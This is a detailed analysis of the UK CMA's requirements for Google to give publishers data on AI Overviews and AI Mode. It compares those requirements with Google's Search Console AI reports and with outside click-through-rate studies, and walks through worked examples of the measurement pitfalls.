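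But AI Overviews still appear when one publisher opts out, so the 20,000 is at best a rough ceiling. It may not even be that, since Google chooses when to show an AI Overview. If it shows them mostly for simple factual questions, people might have clicked less on those pages anyway. Guardian Media Group asked for useful data, but it could not have learned from the comparison what would happen if it opted out. The CMA did not discuss the request separately and kept the metrics it had proposed.

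### Click quality and the referral label

In January the CMA recorded Google's claim that AI Overviews send sites higher-quality visits, meaning visits more likely to lead to a result the site wants, such as a subscription. Publishers told the CMA that they could not check this claim. The CMA thought that knowing the quality of these visits would materially affect whether publishers opted out. It said Google could either provide a measure of click quality or mark the visits so that publishers could measure it themselves.

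The European Publishers Council, Trainline and the News Media Association asked for detailed indicators, such as how much visitors engage with a site, how many of them convert (by buying or subscribing, for instance) and whether the query carried advertising. The Council and the News Media Association also wanted to know whether a visitor was a person or a machine. An AI agent may open a page without anyone seeing the ads on it.

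Guardian Media Group objected to any quality score from Google. It said that it valued all human visitors, whether they had looked for an article or found it by chance, and added, "Determining quality of clicks is for content creators, not an intermediary." It supported the second option, as did six other respondents that the CMA listed, including the News Media Alliance, the Professional Publishers Association and SCiDA.

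Google opposed a new metric, arguing that most publishers could already assess the quality of its referrals by combining Search Console with their own analytics. It also said that being required to produce quality scores would force it to disclose its methods while its competitors kept theirs private.

The CMA rejected the first point and largely accepted the second. Analytics could not identify which visitors came from the AI features, so a publisher with both tools still could not judge those visits. The CMA therefore chose a referral label, which marks each incoming visit as coming from an AI feature or from another part of Search.

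A label on visits from AI results lets each publisher judge their quality by its own measure. Suppose a magazine gets 50 subscriptions from 5,000 labelled visits in a month, and 500 from 100,000 visits through ordinary results. The AI visits convert at 1% and the ordinary ones at 0.5%, so an AI visit produces twice as many subscriptions on average. A shop could compare sales in the same way, and a free news site could compare advertising income. No single score from Google would suit all three, and few publishers would have trusted one, because they wanted to check Google's own claims. The CMA gave both reasons, and added that a label would be less of a burden for Google than a new metric.

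This choice leaves the work to publishers. At the July 2025 meeting, one participant said that many publishers lacked the resources to understand how Google was using their content, and those publishers may struggle to learn much from labelled visits. The label also does not show whether a visitor is human. A publisher can use it to value the visits it would lose by opting out, but not those it would win back. The magazine would have to assume that readers who returned through ordinary listings would subscribe at the usual rate of 0.5%, which might be wrong.

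### What the interpretative notes ask for

The CMA set out its expectations in paragraphs 7 to 9 of the interpretative notes. Under paragraph 7, the data should enable publishers to make informed decisions about whether to use the controls. In the draft, the data was also meant to inform decisions about how easily people can find a publisher's content in the AI features. The CMA dropped this second purpose from the final notes, though it still expects the data to help with it. As a result, a publisher has weaker grounds for complaint if the data is too limited to help it improve its articles than if the data is too limited to help it decide whether to opt out.

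Paragraph 8 lists three kinds of data. The first is impressions, including data on "where" an AI feature credits the publisher. The CMA does not explain whether this means the link's position within the answer, which one publisher had requested in 2025, or only the occasions on which a link appeared. The second is engagement, which includes clicks from links in the AI features and "a means by which publishers can easily identify those clicks". The referral label is based on that phrase. The draft had called more loosely for data that would let publishers assess quality, which would have allowed Google to provide a score.

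The third is the click-through rate, which the CMA describes as the percentage of users who click. It probably means clicks divided by impressions, the usual calculation, since it mentions both in the same sentence. The two measures differ when, for example, one person sees a site's link in four answers and clicks once, which gives a rate of 25% by impressions and 100% by users.

Under paragraph 9, Google should give each publisher its own figures through a widely available platform such as Search Console. Google should keep these figures fully separate from those for ordinary results, including images and videos, and for every search feature that does not use generative AI. This addresses the "Position 0" complaint. It also allows Google to combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode.

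A participant at the February meeting asked how quickly Google would have to supply the figures, and the CMA replied that the draft had no timeframe. The final notes have none either, although the News Media Association had asked for reporting in real time. The marketplace wanted the CMA to state explicitly that the data must be free, to avoid disputes later, but the notes contain nothing about price.

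The order itself requires only "clear and detailed metrics" on how users engage with a publisher's content in the AI features, and does not mention click-through rates or referral labels. The notes give the CMA's view of what would probably satisfy this requirement, but Google may do something else if it can show the CMA that its approach complies. Omitting an item in the notes is therefore not automatically a breach, but Google has to justify the omission. That would be hard for the referral label, because the CMA said in its decision that the order cannot be effective unless publishers can assess click quality.

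Google must also report to the CMA on how far it has followed the notes, every six months for the first year and then annually if the CMA is generally satisfied. Each report must cover the metrics that Google gives publishers and summarise the feedback it has received while developing its changes. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a non-confidential version. The CMA can also revise the notes while the order is in force, for instance when the technology changes, so publishers that still want separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode can keep asking for them.

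## What Google's reports have shown since June 2026

Only Google can count every click on its own pages, so its figures are the most direct evidence of what a publisher would lose by opting out. Google also decides how to count those clicks and when to release the numbers. Until June 2026, it released no separate figures for its AI features.

### One set of totals

In June 2025, Google added AI Mode to a site's Search Console totals, which already included links in AI Overviews. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions* reproduced the rules, which treated AI Mode much like an ordinary results page. A click on a link to an outside page counted as a click, and each follow-up question counted as a new query with its own impressions. Search Engine Land pointed out that site owners could not filter the totals for AI Mode. They could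 not filter them for AI Overviews either.

Suppose a site got 10,000 clicks from Google in one month and again in the same month a year later. Its owner would have seen the same total whether the sources of those clicks had stayed the same or the site had lost 2,000 clicks from its ordinary listings and gained 2,000 from the AI features. In the second case, the site would get a fifth of its Google traffic from the AI features and would take a serious risk by opting out.

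An error in Google's logging made the totals even harder to interpret. According to PPC Land (2026), Search Console recorded too many impressions from 13 May 2025, and Google acknowledged this only in April 2026. Extra impressions lower the click-through rate even when readers' behaviour hasn't changed, so click totals are more reliable for that year. Google added AI Mode to the totals five weeks after the error began, so a publisher whose impressions rose and click-through rate fell that summer could not tell how much of the change came from AI answers and how much from the error.

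Site owners wanted separate figures for AI search. In September 2025 a screenshot circulated online that appeared to show a Search Console filter for AI Overviews, but John Mueller, a search analyst at Google, said no such filter existed.

AI Mode left some traces in the merged data. People reply to the AI with phrases such as "yes please" or "what about salary", and Google logs each reply as a search. For GSC Wizard's *AI Mode Queries in Search Console*, Jan-Willem Bobbink looked for such phrases in the queries of 155 sites. He found that replies grew 21-fold between June 2025 and September 2026, and follow-up questions 39-fold. GSC Wizard sells software for analysing Search Console data. The growth looks dramatic partly because Bobbink's data starts in the month when Google began counting AI Mode. He also notes that most AI Mode queries look like any other search, so his method misses them.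 His study is good evidence that AI Mode was growing within the totals, but a publisher could not use it to work out how many of its own visits came from AI Mode.

### Impressions without clicks

The AI performance report, launched on 3 June 2026, shows AI impressions separately. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes two versions, one for AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search and one for the AI features in Discover. Only the Search version breaks impressions down by device. Site owners can view the Search figures by hour.

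The data starts on 18 May 2026, and Google did not fill in earlier dates, according to Evolv Agency's *Google's New Search Console AI Reporting*. Publishers therefore cannot compare their AI impressions with those from 2025. One advantage of the late start is that it came after Google had acknowledged the logging error.

Google counts impressions differently in the Search and Discover versions of the report. The Search chart counts a site once per AI answer, even if the answer links to several of its pages, while the table of pages counts each page separately. An AI Overview that links to two articles from one newspaper therefore adds one impression to the chart and two to the table. Google's help page for this version, *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, says the two totals can differ for this reason. Under the rules in Google's *Generative AI performance report (Discover)*, both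 articles would count in the chart, but only if the user scrolls the links into view, and only once per session.

These help pages date from before Google added clicks. If the counting rules have stayed the same, the new click-through rates for Search and Discover measure slightly different things. For example, if a reader sees both of the newspaper's articles and clicks one, the rate is 100% in the Search chart (one click, one impression) and 50% in the Discover chart (one click, two impressions).

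The rule about follow-up questions could matter more. For example, 1,000 people might each see a site's link once in an AI Overview, while another 1,000 each ask AI Mode five questions and see the link in every answer. Twenty people in each group might then click it.

| | People | Impressions | Clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| AI Mode | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 0.4% |
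| Combined, as Google reports them | 2,000 | 6,000 | 40 | 0.67% |

People in the two groups are equally likely to click, but the click rate for AI Mode is a fifth of the rate for AI Overviews. As users move to AI Mode, the site's combined rate would fall even if nobody lost interest in the site, and the owner could not tell why. This is a better argument for separate figures than most that publishers put to the CMA. It does not affect the opt-out calculation, though, which depends on the 40 clicks rather than the rate.

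The report's table holds at most 1,000 rows, so a newspaper with tens of thousands of articles has to filter by folder to see beyond its most prominent pages. When a site owner downloads the data, Google replaces unavailable values with zeros, which the owner could easily mistake for real zeros. When Google released the reports worldwide on 31 August, Search Engine Roundtable relayed that a site might not see one because it had too little data, so very small sites may have none.

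### "Billions of clicks"

In July 2026 Google gave a combined click figure for its AI search features. Nick Fox, its senior vice president for knowledge and information, wrote on LinkedIn that Google was sending "billions of clicks to websites every week through AI features in Search alone". TechWyse's *Google Claims AI Search Features Send Billions of Weekly Clicks* found no earlier Google figure for clicks from the AI features alone. Fox also repeated an older claim that Search as a whole sends billions of clicks a day.

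Two numbers given only as "billions" are too imprecise to show what share of Google's clicks come from its AI features. If each is between two and nine billion, the share could be as low as 3% (2 billion out of 63 billion a week) or as high as 64% (9 billion out of 14 billion). The weekly figure also looks smaller when compared with Google's count of more than 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews. Two billion clicks a week would be less than one per user, and nine billion would be fewer than four.

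Even with a more exact figure, no publisher would have known how many of those clicks it received. Southern summed up the position in July: "Google has the number. Websites have impressions." When reporters asked about click data, a Google spokesperson said the company would introduce more metrics over time, roughly what it had said at the launch.

Google released the reports worldwide at the end of August without clicks, and on 2 November, a month before the UK deadline, it said it had nothing to announce about adding more AI data (Southern, 2026, *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*). The CMA probably knew more than publishers did. According to PPC Land, Google had to send the regulator a written plan for complying with the order within a month of 3 June, so the CMA should have known by early July what Google meant to do about clicks.

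In *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*, Abu-Fadel (2026) named the Daily Mail and the review site Trusted Reviews among the publishers that wanted click data before they tried the setting. This supports Southern's June argument, because these publishers could have run a trial without the data and chose not to. This evidence is not conclusive, since missing data is also a convenient reason to put off a risky decision.

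On 29 November an anonymous source told Barry Schwartz that click data would arrive in the coming weeks. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console To Add Click Data For Generative AI Features Report*, guessed that Google would start with a small group of users and expand slowly. Google made the data available to sites around the world within two days.

### What Google added on 1 December

Google added clicks and click-through rates to both versions of the report. It also announced query groups, which sort the searches that led to a site's AI impressions into topics, and a figure called AI impression share.

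The click data was available immediately. Wilson-Beales analysed it the same day, and Clint Sanchez of the marketing agency BlakSheep Creative had compared several clients' sites by 6 December. Sanchez (2026) writes in *Search Console AI Clicks* that the report already held about three months of click history. Publishers could therefore check their figures before the order came into force. But if the history goes back no further than early September, a publisher that opted out over the summer has no record of the AI clicks it gave up.

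Publishers can break the clicks down by page, which is useful because the opt-out works by folder. A newspaper that is thinking of excluding its recipes can filter the report to that folder and see how many clicks it could lose, which is A in the calculation for the recipes alone. The value of A is still somewhat uncertain for news pages, because Wilson-Beales found nothing in Google's help pages about whether the report counts clicks on Top Stories headlines inside an AI Overview.

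A site's overall Search totals also include its AI clicks, so adding the two figures would count some visits twice. Subtracting the AI clicks gives the number from the rest of Search. If a site has 50,000 Search clicks and 4,000 are AI clicks, the other 46,000 came from elsewhere in Search. Impressions are harder to subtract. When a site's link appears both in an AI Overview and in the listing below it, Google may count one impression in the overall total and the same one in the AI report. Subtraction would then remove the ordinary listing's impression and make its click-through rate look too high. For Discover, Wilson-Beales could not establish from the help pages whether the main totals include the AI figures, so it is unclear whether even clicks can be subtracted.

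Along with the data, Google published new claims about its traffic, including that nearly a third of clicks from its AI features in Search go to a site the user has not visited from Search in the past year. Google gave no matching figure for ordinary results, so it is unclear whether the AI features are any better at bringing publishers new readers. Sites cannot check the claim using clicks, impressions and click-through rates.

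#### Query groups and privacy

Publishers had asked which queries bring up an AI answer, and query groups give them part of that information. A gardening site, for example, might learn that it appears for searches about pruning roses without seeing what anyone typed. Google said that so many individual queries are unique that it could not show them and still meet its privacy standards, according to Schwartz's *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*.

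This argument is reasonable for unique queries. Someone who types three sentences about a medical problem into AI Mode could be identifiable from them, especially to a small clinic whose site appeared in the answer. The argument is weaker for queries that many people type in the same words. Bobbink found "yes please" and similar replies in the ordinary Search Console data, which suggests that Google already shows some of these queries. Google could presumably show common AI queries in the AI report too and group only the rare ones.

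Microsoft's report for Bing instead shows grounding queries, the searches an AI system runs to answer a user's question. A site owner can see what the system was looking for without reading the user's exact words. This avoids much of the privacy problem, but a system may still copy a revealing detail from the question into its search.

Bing's grounding queries are more useful than Google's groups to an editor who wants to know why a page keeps appearing in an answer, or whether the system has misunderstood the page. Microsoft launched its report without click data, however, so the queries are less useful for deciding whether to opt out. Publishers also cannot safely use them to fill the gap in Google's report, because the two companies' systems may search for different things in response to the same question.

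#### AI impression share

Impression share is the least clear of the additions. Going by its name, it is presumably the proportion of AI answers on a topic that link to a site. Google reports it in bands of 20 percentage points, according to Sanchez. If one band runs from 20% to 40%, a site that climbs from 22% to 38% stays in the same band, while one that climbs from 39% to 41% moves up to the next.

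Impression share measures how prominent a site is, but it doesn't measure how easily Google could replace it. A newspaper whose links appear in 90% of the answers about a court case may appear alongside five competitors in every one of them, so a high share doesn't prove that Google needs the newspaper.

Sources differ on whether query groups and impression share were working when Google announced them. Southern described both as "coming" on 1 December, but Sanchez wrote about them as current features five days later. Google may have released them to some accounts before others, as it did with the report.

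### How the reports compare with the CMA's list

By early December Google had supplied most of the data listed in the CMA's interpretative notes.

| What the CMA expects | What Google provides | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions in the AI features | Since June, by page, country and date | Yes |
| Data on "where" an AI feature credits the publisher | The pages linked, but no position within the answer | Depends on what "where" means |
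| Clicks from the AI features | Since 1 December | Yes |
| A means of easily identifying those clicks | Totals by page; no referral label among the December additions | Probably not |
| Click-through rate | Clicks divided by impressions | Yes, on the usual definition |
| Figures separate from ordinary results | A separate AI report, but the overall Search totals still include AI clicks | Mostly |
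| A widely available platform | Search Console, free and worldwide, though sites with little AI data may have no report | Mostly |

The referral label is the most important item still missing. Browsers often tell a site which page a visitor came from, but in June CMSWire's *Google Adds AI Visibility Reports to Search Console* noted that this information is often hidden for visits from AI Mode. Without a label, a publisher can see in Search Console that an article received 300 AI clicks last month but cannot find those 300 visitors in its own analytics. It therefore has A for the calculation but not v_A, the value of each lost visit.

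The CMA intended publishers to be able to judge the quality of their visits, which a monthly total for a page does not let them do. Google would therefore have a weak defence if it argued that its click counts already give publishers "a means" of identifying the clicks, even though the notes do not use the word "label". Google could also be planning a label or offer the CMA some other method.

Google's reports lack some things publishers want, but these gaps don't breach the CMA's requirements. AI Overviews and AI Mode still share one set of figures, which the CMA allowed. Wilson-Beales also reports that the AI figures are not in the Search Console API, which other software uses to collect a site's data automatically. The notes call only for a platform such as Search Console, so Google has no clear duty to add them. Leaving them out makes the figures harder to use. A publishing group with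 40 sites has to open or export the reports one by one, and outside analytics tools that rely on the API cannot combine the AI clicks with sales or subscriptions. Large publishers can pay someone to do this every week, but a small one may in practice only check the totals now and then.

The CMA will have to decide whether all this is enough. Google's first compliance report covers the six months to 3 December 2026 and is due by 3 January 2027, according to PPC Land. The compliance officer Google has to appoint must explain in the report how far the company has met the order, and support the explanation with data and internal documents. Publishers had no AI click data until the last three days of that period.

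## First readings of the AI click data

When Google released the click data on 1 December 2026, it claimed in a blog post, *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026), that 50% of sites that get impressions in Search's AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Schwartz quoted the sentence the same morning and said that such statements from Google make him chuckle.

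If half the sites do better in the AI features, the other half do the same or worse, so the site in the middle has about the same click-through rate there as elsewhere. Google left out sites that appear in AI answers only occasionally and counted the rest equally, however many AI impressions they get. It also ignored the size of the difference, so a site with a rate of 2.1% in the AI features and 2.0% elsewhere counts towards the 50% as much as one with 6% and 1%.

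The comparison with "Search overall" can also mislead in either direction. A site's overall click rate includes listings far down the results page, which few people click. A site that mostly ranks low could therefore have a higher rate in AI answers simply because they appear at the top. The opposite can happen when a site appears both in an AI Overview and in the listings below it. If Google counts that as one impression in the overall total, a click on either link raises the overall rate, but only a click in the AI Overview raises the AI rate.

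### Publishers and small businesses

Google's claim did not hold for most of the sites that Wilson-Beales checked on the day of the release. He writes a reader-funded newsletter for publishers, and most of his results are for publishers' sites. He described the results without giving figures and warned that his sites were not a fair sample of the web. On the typical site, the AI features in Search supplied a "noticeable minority" of clicks from web search, usually at a lower rate than the site's overall rate.

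AI impressions in Search rose on every site between the two periods he compared, while click-through rates fell on most. Because impressions rose, the lower rates do not necessarily mean fewer visits. Part of the fall could also come from people asking more follow-up questions in AI Mode.

The gap was much wider in Discover. On most of the publisher sites, AI features accounted for a large part of the site's visibility there but a much smaller part of its clicks. Wilson-Beales suggested that the summaries may satisfy people, or that Google may show them on stories that would have attracted few clicks anyway, and said it is impossible to tell from the report which explanation is right. His Discover findings do not contradict Google's claim, which covered only Search, but they suggest that many publishers would lose few Discover clicks by opting out.

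Small businesses had better results at Sanchez's agency, which compared clients' figures for 5 September to 4 December.

| Client | Click-through rate in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Click-through rate in Search overall |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle title and registration service | 2.8% | 1.45% |
| Bin cleaning company | 2.4% | 1.52% |
| Bail bonds company | 1.8% | 1.05% |
| Commercial cleaning company | 1.6% | 0.41% |
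| Portable storage company | 1.2% | 0.25% |

The overall figures include the AI clicks, so the table understates the difference between AI answers and the rest of Search. The title service had 1,710 AI clicks from 60,500 AI impressions, and those clicks were about half of its total from Google. At its overall click rate of 1.45%, that means roughly 236,000 impressions in total. Without the AI clicks and impressions, its rate for the rest of Search was about 1%, a little over a third of its AI rate.

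Sanchez chose five clients with enough AI traffic to compare, which probably favours sites that do well in AI answers. If Google's 50% is right, the chance that AI would do better on all five is 1 in 32, but that assumes the sites were picked at random. He writes in his summary that AI did better on "most" of the agency's client sites, not all. The agency also sells search optimisation and advertises a free "AI Click Check" beside the results, so it gains if business owners think AI answers bring customers.

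The difference between the two groups may still be real. Someone who asks how to transfer a vehicle title may still need a company to do the paperwork after reading an AI answer, while someone who asks who won an election may need nothing more. Another explanation, suggested by the low overall rates of the storage and commercial cleaning companies, is that their ordinary listings may rank too low to attract many clicks.

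Marie Haynes, a search consultant, examined her own data on 4 December. *Google's Generative AI Click Reports In GSC* (Haynes, 2026) uses it to show site owners what they can do with the reports. One owner's data is useful for this, but it cannot confirm or refute a claim about half of all sites with daily AI impressions.

Schwartz polled a wider group, his followers on X and LinkedIn. More of them reported a higher rate in the main Search report than in the AI report, but not by a large margin. That is close to Google's even split, though people who follow search news and choose to answer a poll may not have typical sites. The polls were still open when he described them.

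### Why Google's 50% and a low combined rate can both be true

*Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reported on 1 December that, in an early check of ten sites, the combined click-through rate from AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate from web search. This seemed to count against Google. But Google counted sites, whereas a combined rate is normally total clicks divided by total impressions, so large sites dominate it.

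Suppose there are only two sites, one small and one large, and each gets as many impressions in the AI features as in the ordinary results.

| | Impressions in each place | AI clicks | AI rate | Ordinary clicks | Ordinary rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small site | 10,000 | 600 | 6% | 400 | 4% |
| Large site | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 30,000 | 3% |
| Both together | 1,010,000 | 10,600 | 1.05% | 30,400 | 3.01% |

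The small site's AI rate is higher than its ordinary rate, but for the two sites together the AI rate is about a third of the ordinary one. Google compares AI features with Search overall, which includes the AI clicks, but the AI rate is still higher only for the small site. That site has an AI rate of 6% and an overall rate of 5%, while the large site has an AI rate of 1% and an overall rate of 2%. Together, the two sites have an AI rate of 1.05% and an overall rate of 2.03%.

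One site can dominate real figures just as heavily. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) covers about ten sites, which together had 165 million AI impressions and roughly 250,000 AI clicks, a combined rate of 0.15%. Individual rates ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%, and half the sites were below 1%. A single site accounted for 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks, so its rate was about 0.11%. Without it, the combined rate would be about 0.66%, more than four times as high.

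Schwartz runs Search Engine Roundtable and a web services company, and he looked at sites available to him rather than a random selection. On Search Engine Roundtable, the AI rate was 0.7% and the overall rate was 0.4%. He found the same pattern on many similar sites and the reverse on others, and concluded that the rate depends on the query, the content and whether the AI answer gives people a reason to click.

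The mix of pages within a site can have a similar effect. Southern (2026) reported on 7 December, in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages*, that AI click-through rates were lower than regular ones across whole sites, but higher on the same pages for every page type except homepages. Both can be true because a site-wide rate depends on which pages people see as well as how often they click.

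Homepages could explain much of the difference. People who type a newspaper's name into Google usually want its homepage and click the first link to it. Suppose a newspaper has 100,000 impressions in the ordinary results. Its homepage gets 10,000 of them with a click rate of 30%, and its articles get 90,000 with a click rate of 1%, so the site-wide rate is 3.9%. The newspaper also has 100,000 impressions in AI answers, of which the homepage gets 1,000 with a click rate of 10% and the articles get 99,000 with a click rate of 1.5%. The articles have a higher click rate in AI answers than in the ordinary results, but the site-wide rate in AI answers is only about 1.6%. An editor looking only at the site-wide rates might wrongly conclude that readers ignore links to the newspaper's articles in AI answers.

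Wilson-Beales also divided the pages with the most AI clicks on two sites by publication date. On both sites, recent articles had higher AI rates. Their overall Search figures were higher too, so the pattern may have more to do with news than with AI. Older articles still brought in a useful share of those pages' AI clicks. He therefore advised publishers to compare each section with its own overall rate.

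### Rates and the number of clicks at stake

Most of these readings compare rates, which don't show how many clicks a publisher would lose by opting out. The dominant site in Schwartz's group had a rate of 0.11%, near the bottom of the range, but it received about 171,000 AI clicks, more than all the other sites combined. The low rate could lead its owner to underestimate how many visits the site would lose. To judge how serious the loss would be, the owner would need to compare those clicks with the site's total clicks from Google.

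That comparison gives very different results for different sites. The title service gets about half its Google clicks from AI answers, so it could lose up to half of that traffic by opting out. For Wilson-Beales's typical publisher, the AI share in Search is less than half, and one of his sites had almost no AI traffic in Discover. Without click data in June, the title service would have known that it had tens of thousands of AI impressions, but not that opting out could lose it so much of its Google traffic.

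### Headline links in Top Stories boxes

The AI click count may mislead news publishers, because it is unclear whether Google includes clicks on the Top Stories headlines inside AI Overviews. Google's June help page says the AI report uses web search data, the same category as in the main performance report, but this does not show how Google classifies a headline inside an AI answer.

If Google counts these clicks, a high AI rate may partly reflect people choosing from a familiar row of headlines. This could help explain why recent articles do well, although they also do well in Search generally.

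The counting rule matters more to the opt-out because it is also unclear whether a site that opts out would lose these headline links. Suppose a newspaper gets 500 clicks a month from source links in AI Overviews and 1,500 from headlines in the Top Stories boxes inside them.

| | AI clicks in Google's report | Clicks lost if opting out removes the headlines | Clicks lost if the headlines stay |
|---|---|---|---|
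| Google counts headline clicks | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Google does not count them | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |

The report would give the right number in two of the four cases. In another, it would overstate the loss fourfold, which might deter the newspaper from opting out. In the last, the newspaper would expect to lose 500 clicks but actually lose 2,000. Google could remove the uncertainty by stating how it counts the headlines and what happens to them when a site opts out.

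Until then, Wilson-Beales suggests that publishers pick ten stories with high AI click-through rates, search for their main topics while the stories are live, and save screenshots showing where the links appear. He says this would show whether the question affects the publisher, but would not prove how Google counts the clicks. One difficulty is that the report combines all the searches that lead to a page, and the same article may be a headline in one AI Overview and a cited source in another.

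### Readers who did not click

Click-through rates cannot show how many people would have visited a site if the AI answer had not satisfied them. A site may have a high click-through rate from AI Overviews and still lose many readers. Suppose 1,000 people make the same search, and 40 of them would click a site's listing if there were no AI Overview. When Google adds an AI Overview that links to the site, 20 people click that link and 5 click the listing below. The AI link has a rate of 2% and the listing 0.5%, so the AI Overview looks like the better source of readers, even though the site gets 25 visits instead of 40.

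Google's 50% could therefore be correct even if AI answers reduce visits to most of the sites it counted. The low click rates that others found do not prove a loss either, because a site without a prominent listing for a query may gain a few visits from a link in an AI Overview, even if hardly anyone clicks it.

The click data also doesn't show R, the ordinary clicks that a site would gain by opting out. Wilson-Beales therefore calls a site's AI clicks the traffic "exposed" by opting out, rather than the traffic it would lose. If 1,000 of the title service's 1,710 AI visits would have come through its ordinary listings anyway, and opting out brought no other visits, it would lose 710 visits over the three months. If only 100 would have come that way, it would lose 1,610, but its report would show the same 1,710 clicks.

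## Outside measurements of clicks around AI answers

Publishers had outside figures on clicks around AI answers long before they had Google's. By June 2026, researchers had followed what people did after seeing an AI Overview, marketing firms had tracked click-through rates across millions of searches, and some publishers had given the CMA their own records. A publisher could learn from these sources that few people click the links in AI answers, but not how many of those clicks went to its own site.

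### What people do after seeing an AI Overview

In March 2025, the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that when a results page had an AI summary, participants clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a link inside the summary on 1%. When a page had no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

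Pew could see which pages people opened but not what Google had shown them, so it reran all 68,879 searches in April, and 18% produced an AI summary. Google may have shown a summary in April but not in March, or the reverse, so Pew probably put some searches in the wrong group. Random errors like these would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it was. Pew also checked only the first three links in each summary, so the 1% may be slightly too low.

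A publisher could have used that 1% to estimate A, the clicks it would lose by opting out. Most summaries cited at least three sources. If people clicked the first three equally often, each link had a click-through rate of about 0.33%, and a publisher with a million AI impressions a month could have expected about 3,300 AI clicks. But the rates on the sites that Schwartz examined in December 2026 ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%, which would mean 900 to 47,400 clicks.

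The panel was also far too small for a publisher to measure its own click rate. If 18% of the panel's 91,121 visits to Google were to pages with a summary, a 1% click rate would give about 160 clicks across all websites. Pew found that 5% of links went to news sites, so if clicks were proportional to links, news sites would have received about eight.

The 2026 panels are larger but measure something different. SparkToro's *In 2026, Less than One Third of Google Searches* (2026) used data from the web analytics company Similarweb and found that 68.01% of US Google searches ended without a click between January and April, up from 60.45% in 2024. The 2024 figure came from another company's panel, so some of the rise may reflect different users. SparkToro left out searches in Google's mobile app and counted clicks on ads and Google's own sites, such as YouTube. The study does not isolate how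 much of the rise is due to AI Overviews, as Search Engine Land's *Google zero-click searches hit 68% in early 2026* (2026) noted. AI Mode can explain very little of the rise, because only 0.34% of searches led there.

The share of clicks going to ordinary results in the research firm Datos's US panel fell from 44.9% in March 2026 to 40% in June, according to EMARKETER's *Google is keeping more search traffic in its own ecosystem*. Google announced new AI features for Search in May and finished a ranking update in early June, but the panel data cannot show whether either caused the fall.

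Panel data is also weak evidence of the total number of clicks. Southern pointed out that SparkToro measures clicks per search, while Reid's claim that clicks were "relatively stable" concerns the total. SparkToro found that the share of searches with at least one click had fallen by 22.9% since 2024. If people made about 30% more searches over the same period, the number of searches leading to a click would be unchanged, but only Google has the figures to check whether they did.

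### Which searches get an AI answer

Pew's 15% and 8% come from different searches, so they don't establish that AI Overviews cut clicks by almost half. Google showed a summary for 8% of searches of one or two words, 53% of those with ten or more, and 60% of those that began with a question word. Someone who types "bbc" wants to open a website, while a person asking how many ounces are in a pound might have read the answer on the results page without clicking even before AI Overviews existed.

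Researchers call this problem "selection". Suppose people click a result in 30% of searches for a website's name and 10% of quick factual questions, and Google then adds AI answers only to the questions. Even if the AI answers have no effect on people's behaviour, searches with them will have a click rate two-thirds lower than the others.

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) dealt with part of the problem by reanalysing Pew's data with a statistical model that allowed for the length and form of each search and for some people clicking more than others. In the raw figures, the odds of a click (clicks divided by visits without a click) are about 51% lower with an AI Overview. In the model, they are about 46% lower for a simple three-word search and a little under 40% lower for a ten-word one.

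Length and form therefore explain only some of the gap. But the model cannot distinguish a search for who won a match from a search for someone to mend a roof, and a person looking for a roofer is much more likely to need a website. Chapekis and colleagues say they cannot make causal claims from this data.

### Click-through rates across many sites

Seer Interactive has tracked click-through rates in the ordinary results since before most publishers could see any AI data. Its latest report, *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), covers 53 brands and 5.47 million search queries.

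| Month | Rate on queries with an AI Overview | Rate on queries without one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3.19% | 2.75% |
| December 2025 | 1.31% | 3.16% |
| February 2026 | 2.36% | 3.82% |

In January 2025, the click rate was 16% higher for the queries with AI Overviews. This is more likely to come from the way Seer labelled the queries than from AI Overviews increasing clicks. Seer recently checked whether Google showed an AI Overview for each query and applied the result to every earlier month, so some queries in the first column probably had no AI Overview in January 2025. If so, Google later added AI Overviews to queries that had a higher click rate than average, and the later gap between the columns understates how much AI Overviews reduced clicks.

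The rate on queries with AI Overviews rose from 1.3% in December to 2.4% in February, although Seer had predicted that it would keep falling in 2026. The rate on the other queries rose too, so some of the recovery may be unrelated to AI Overviews. Seer accepts that the recovery could be seasonal.

Seer's click-through rates can also change while the number of clicks stays the same. Between September and October 2025, the rate on queries where the AI Overview linked to the brand's site fell from 2.52% to 1.21% because impressions rose from 15.8 million to 33.1 million while clicks stayed at about 400,000.

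The figures also depend on which queries Seer includes. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Seer first gave the July 2025 click-through rate as 0.57% and later as 1.8%. Seer's earlier editions covered only informational queries, from 42 organisations, which may explain the difference. A publisher relying on these figures would have had to triple its estimate between editions.

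Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, used a comparison group to try to account for selection. In *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*, Law took 150,000 search terms that had an AI Overview in December 2025 and 150,000 informational terms that did not. For both groups, he compared the top result's desktop click-through rate in December 2023, before AI Overviews, with the rate two years later.

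The rate fell from 7.6% to 3.9% on the terms without AI Overviews. Law assumed that the rate on the other terms would have fallen in the same proportion without AI Overviews, from 7.3% to 3.7%. The actual rate was 1.6%, 58% lower than that estimate. The same method gave smaller losses lower down the page, from 50.8% in second place to 19.4% in tenth.

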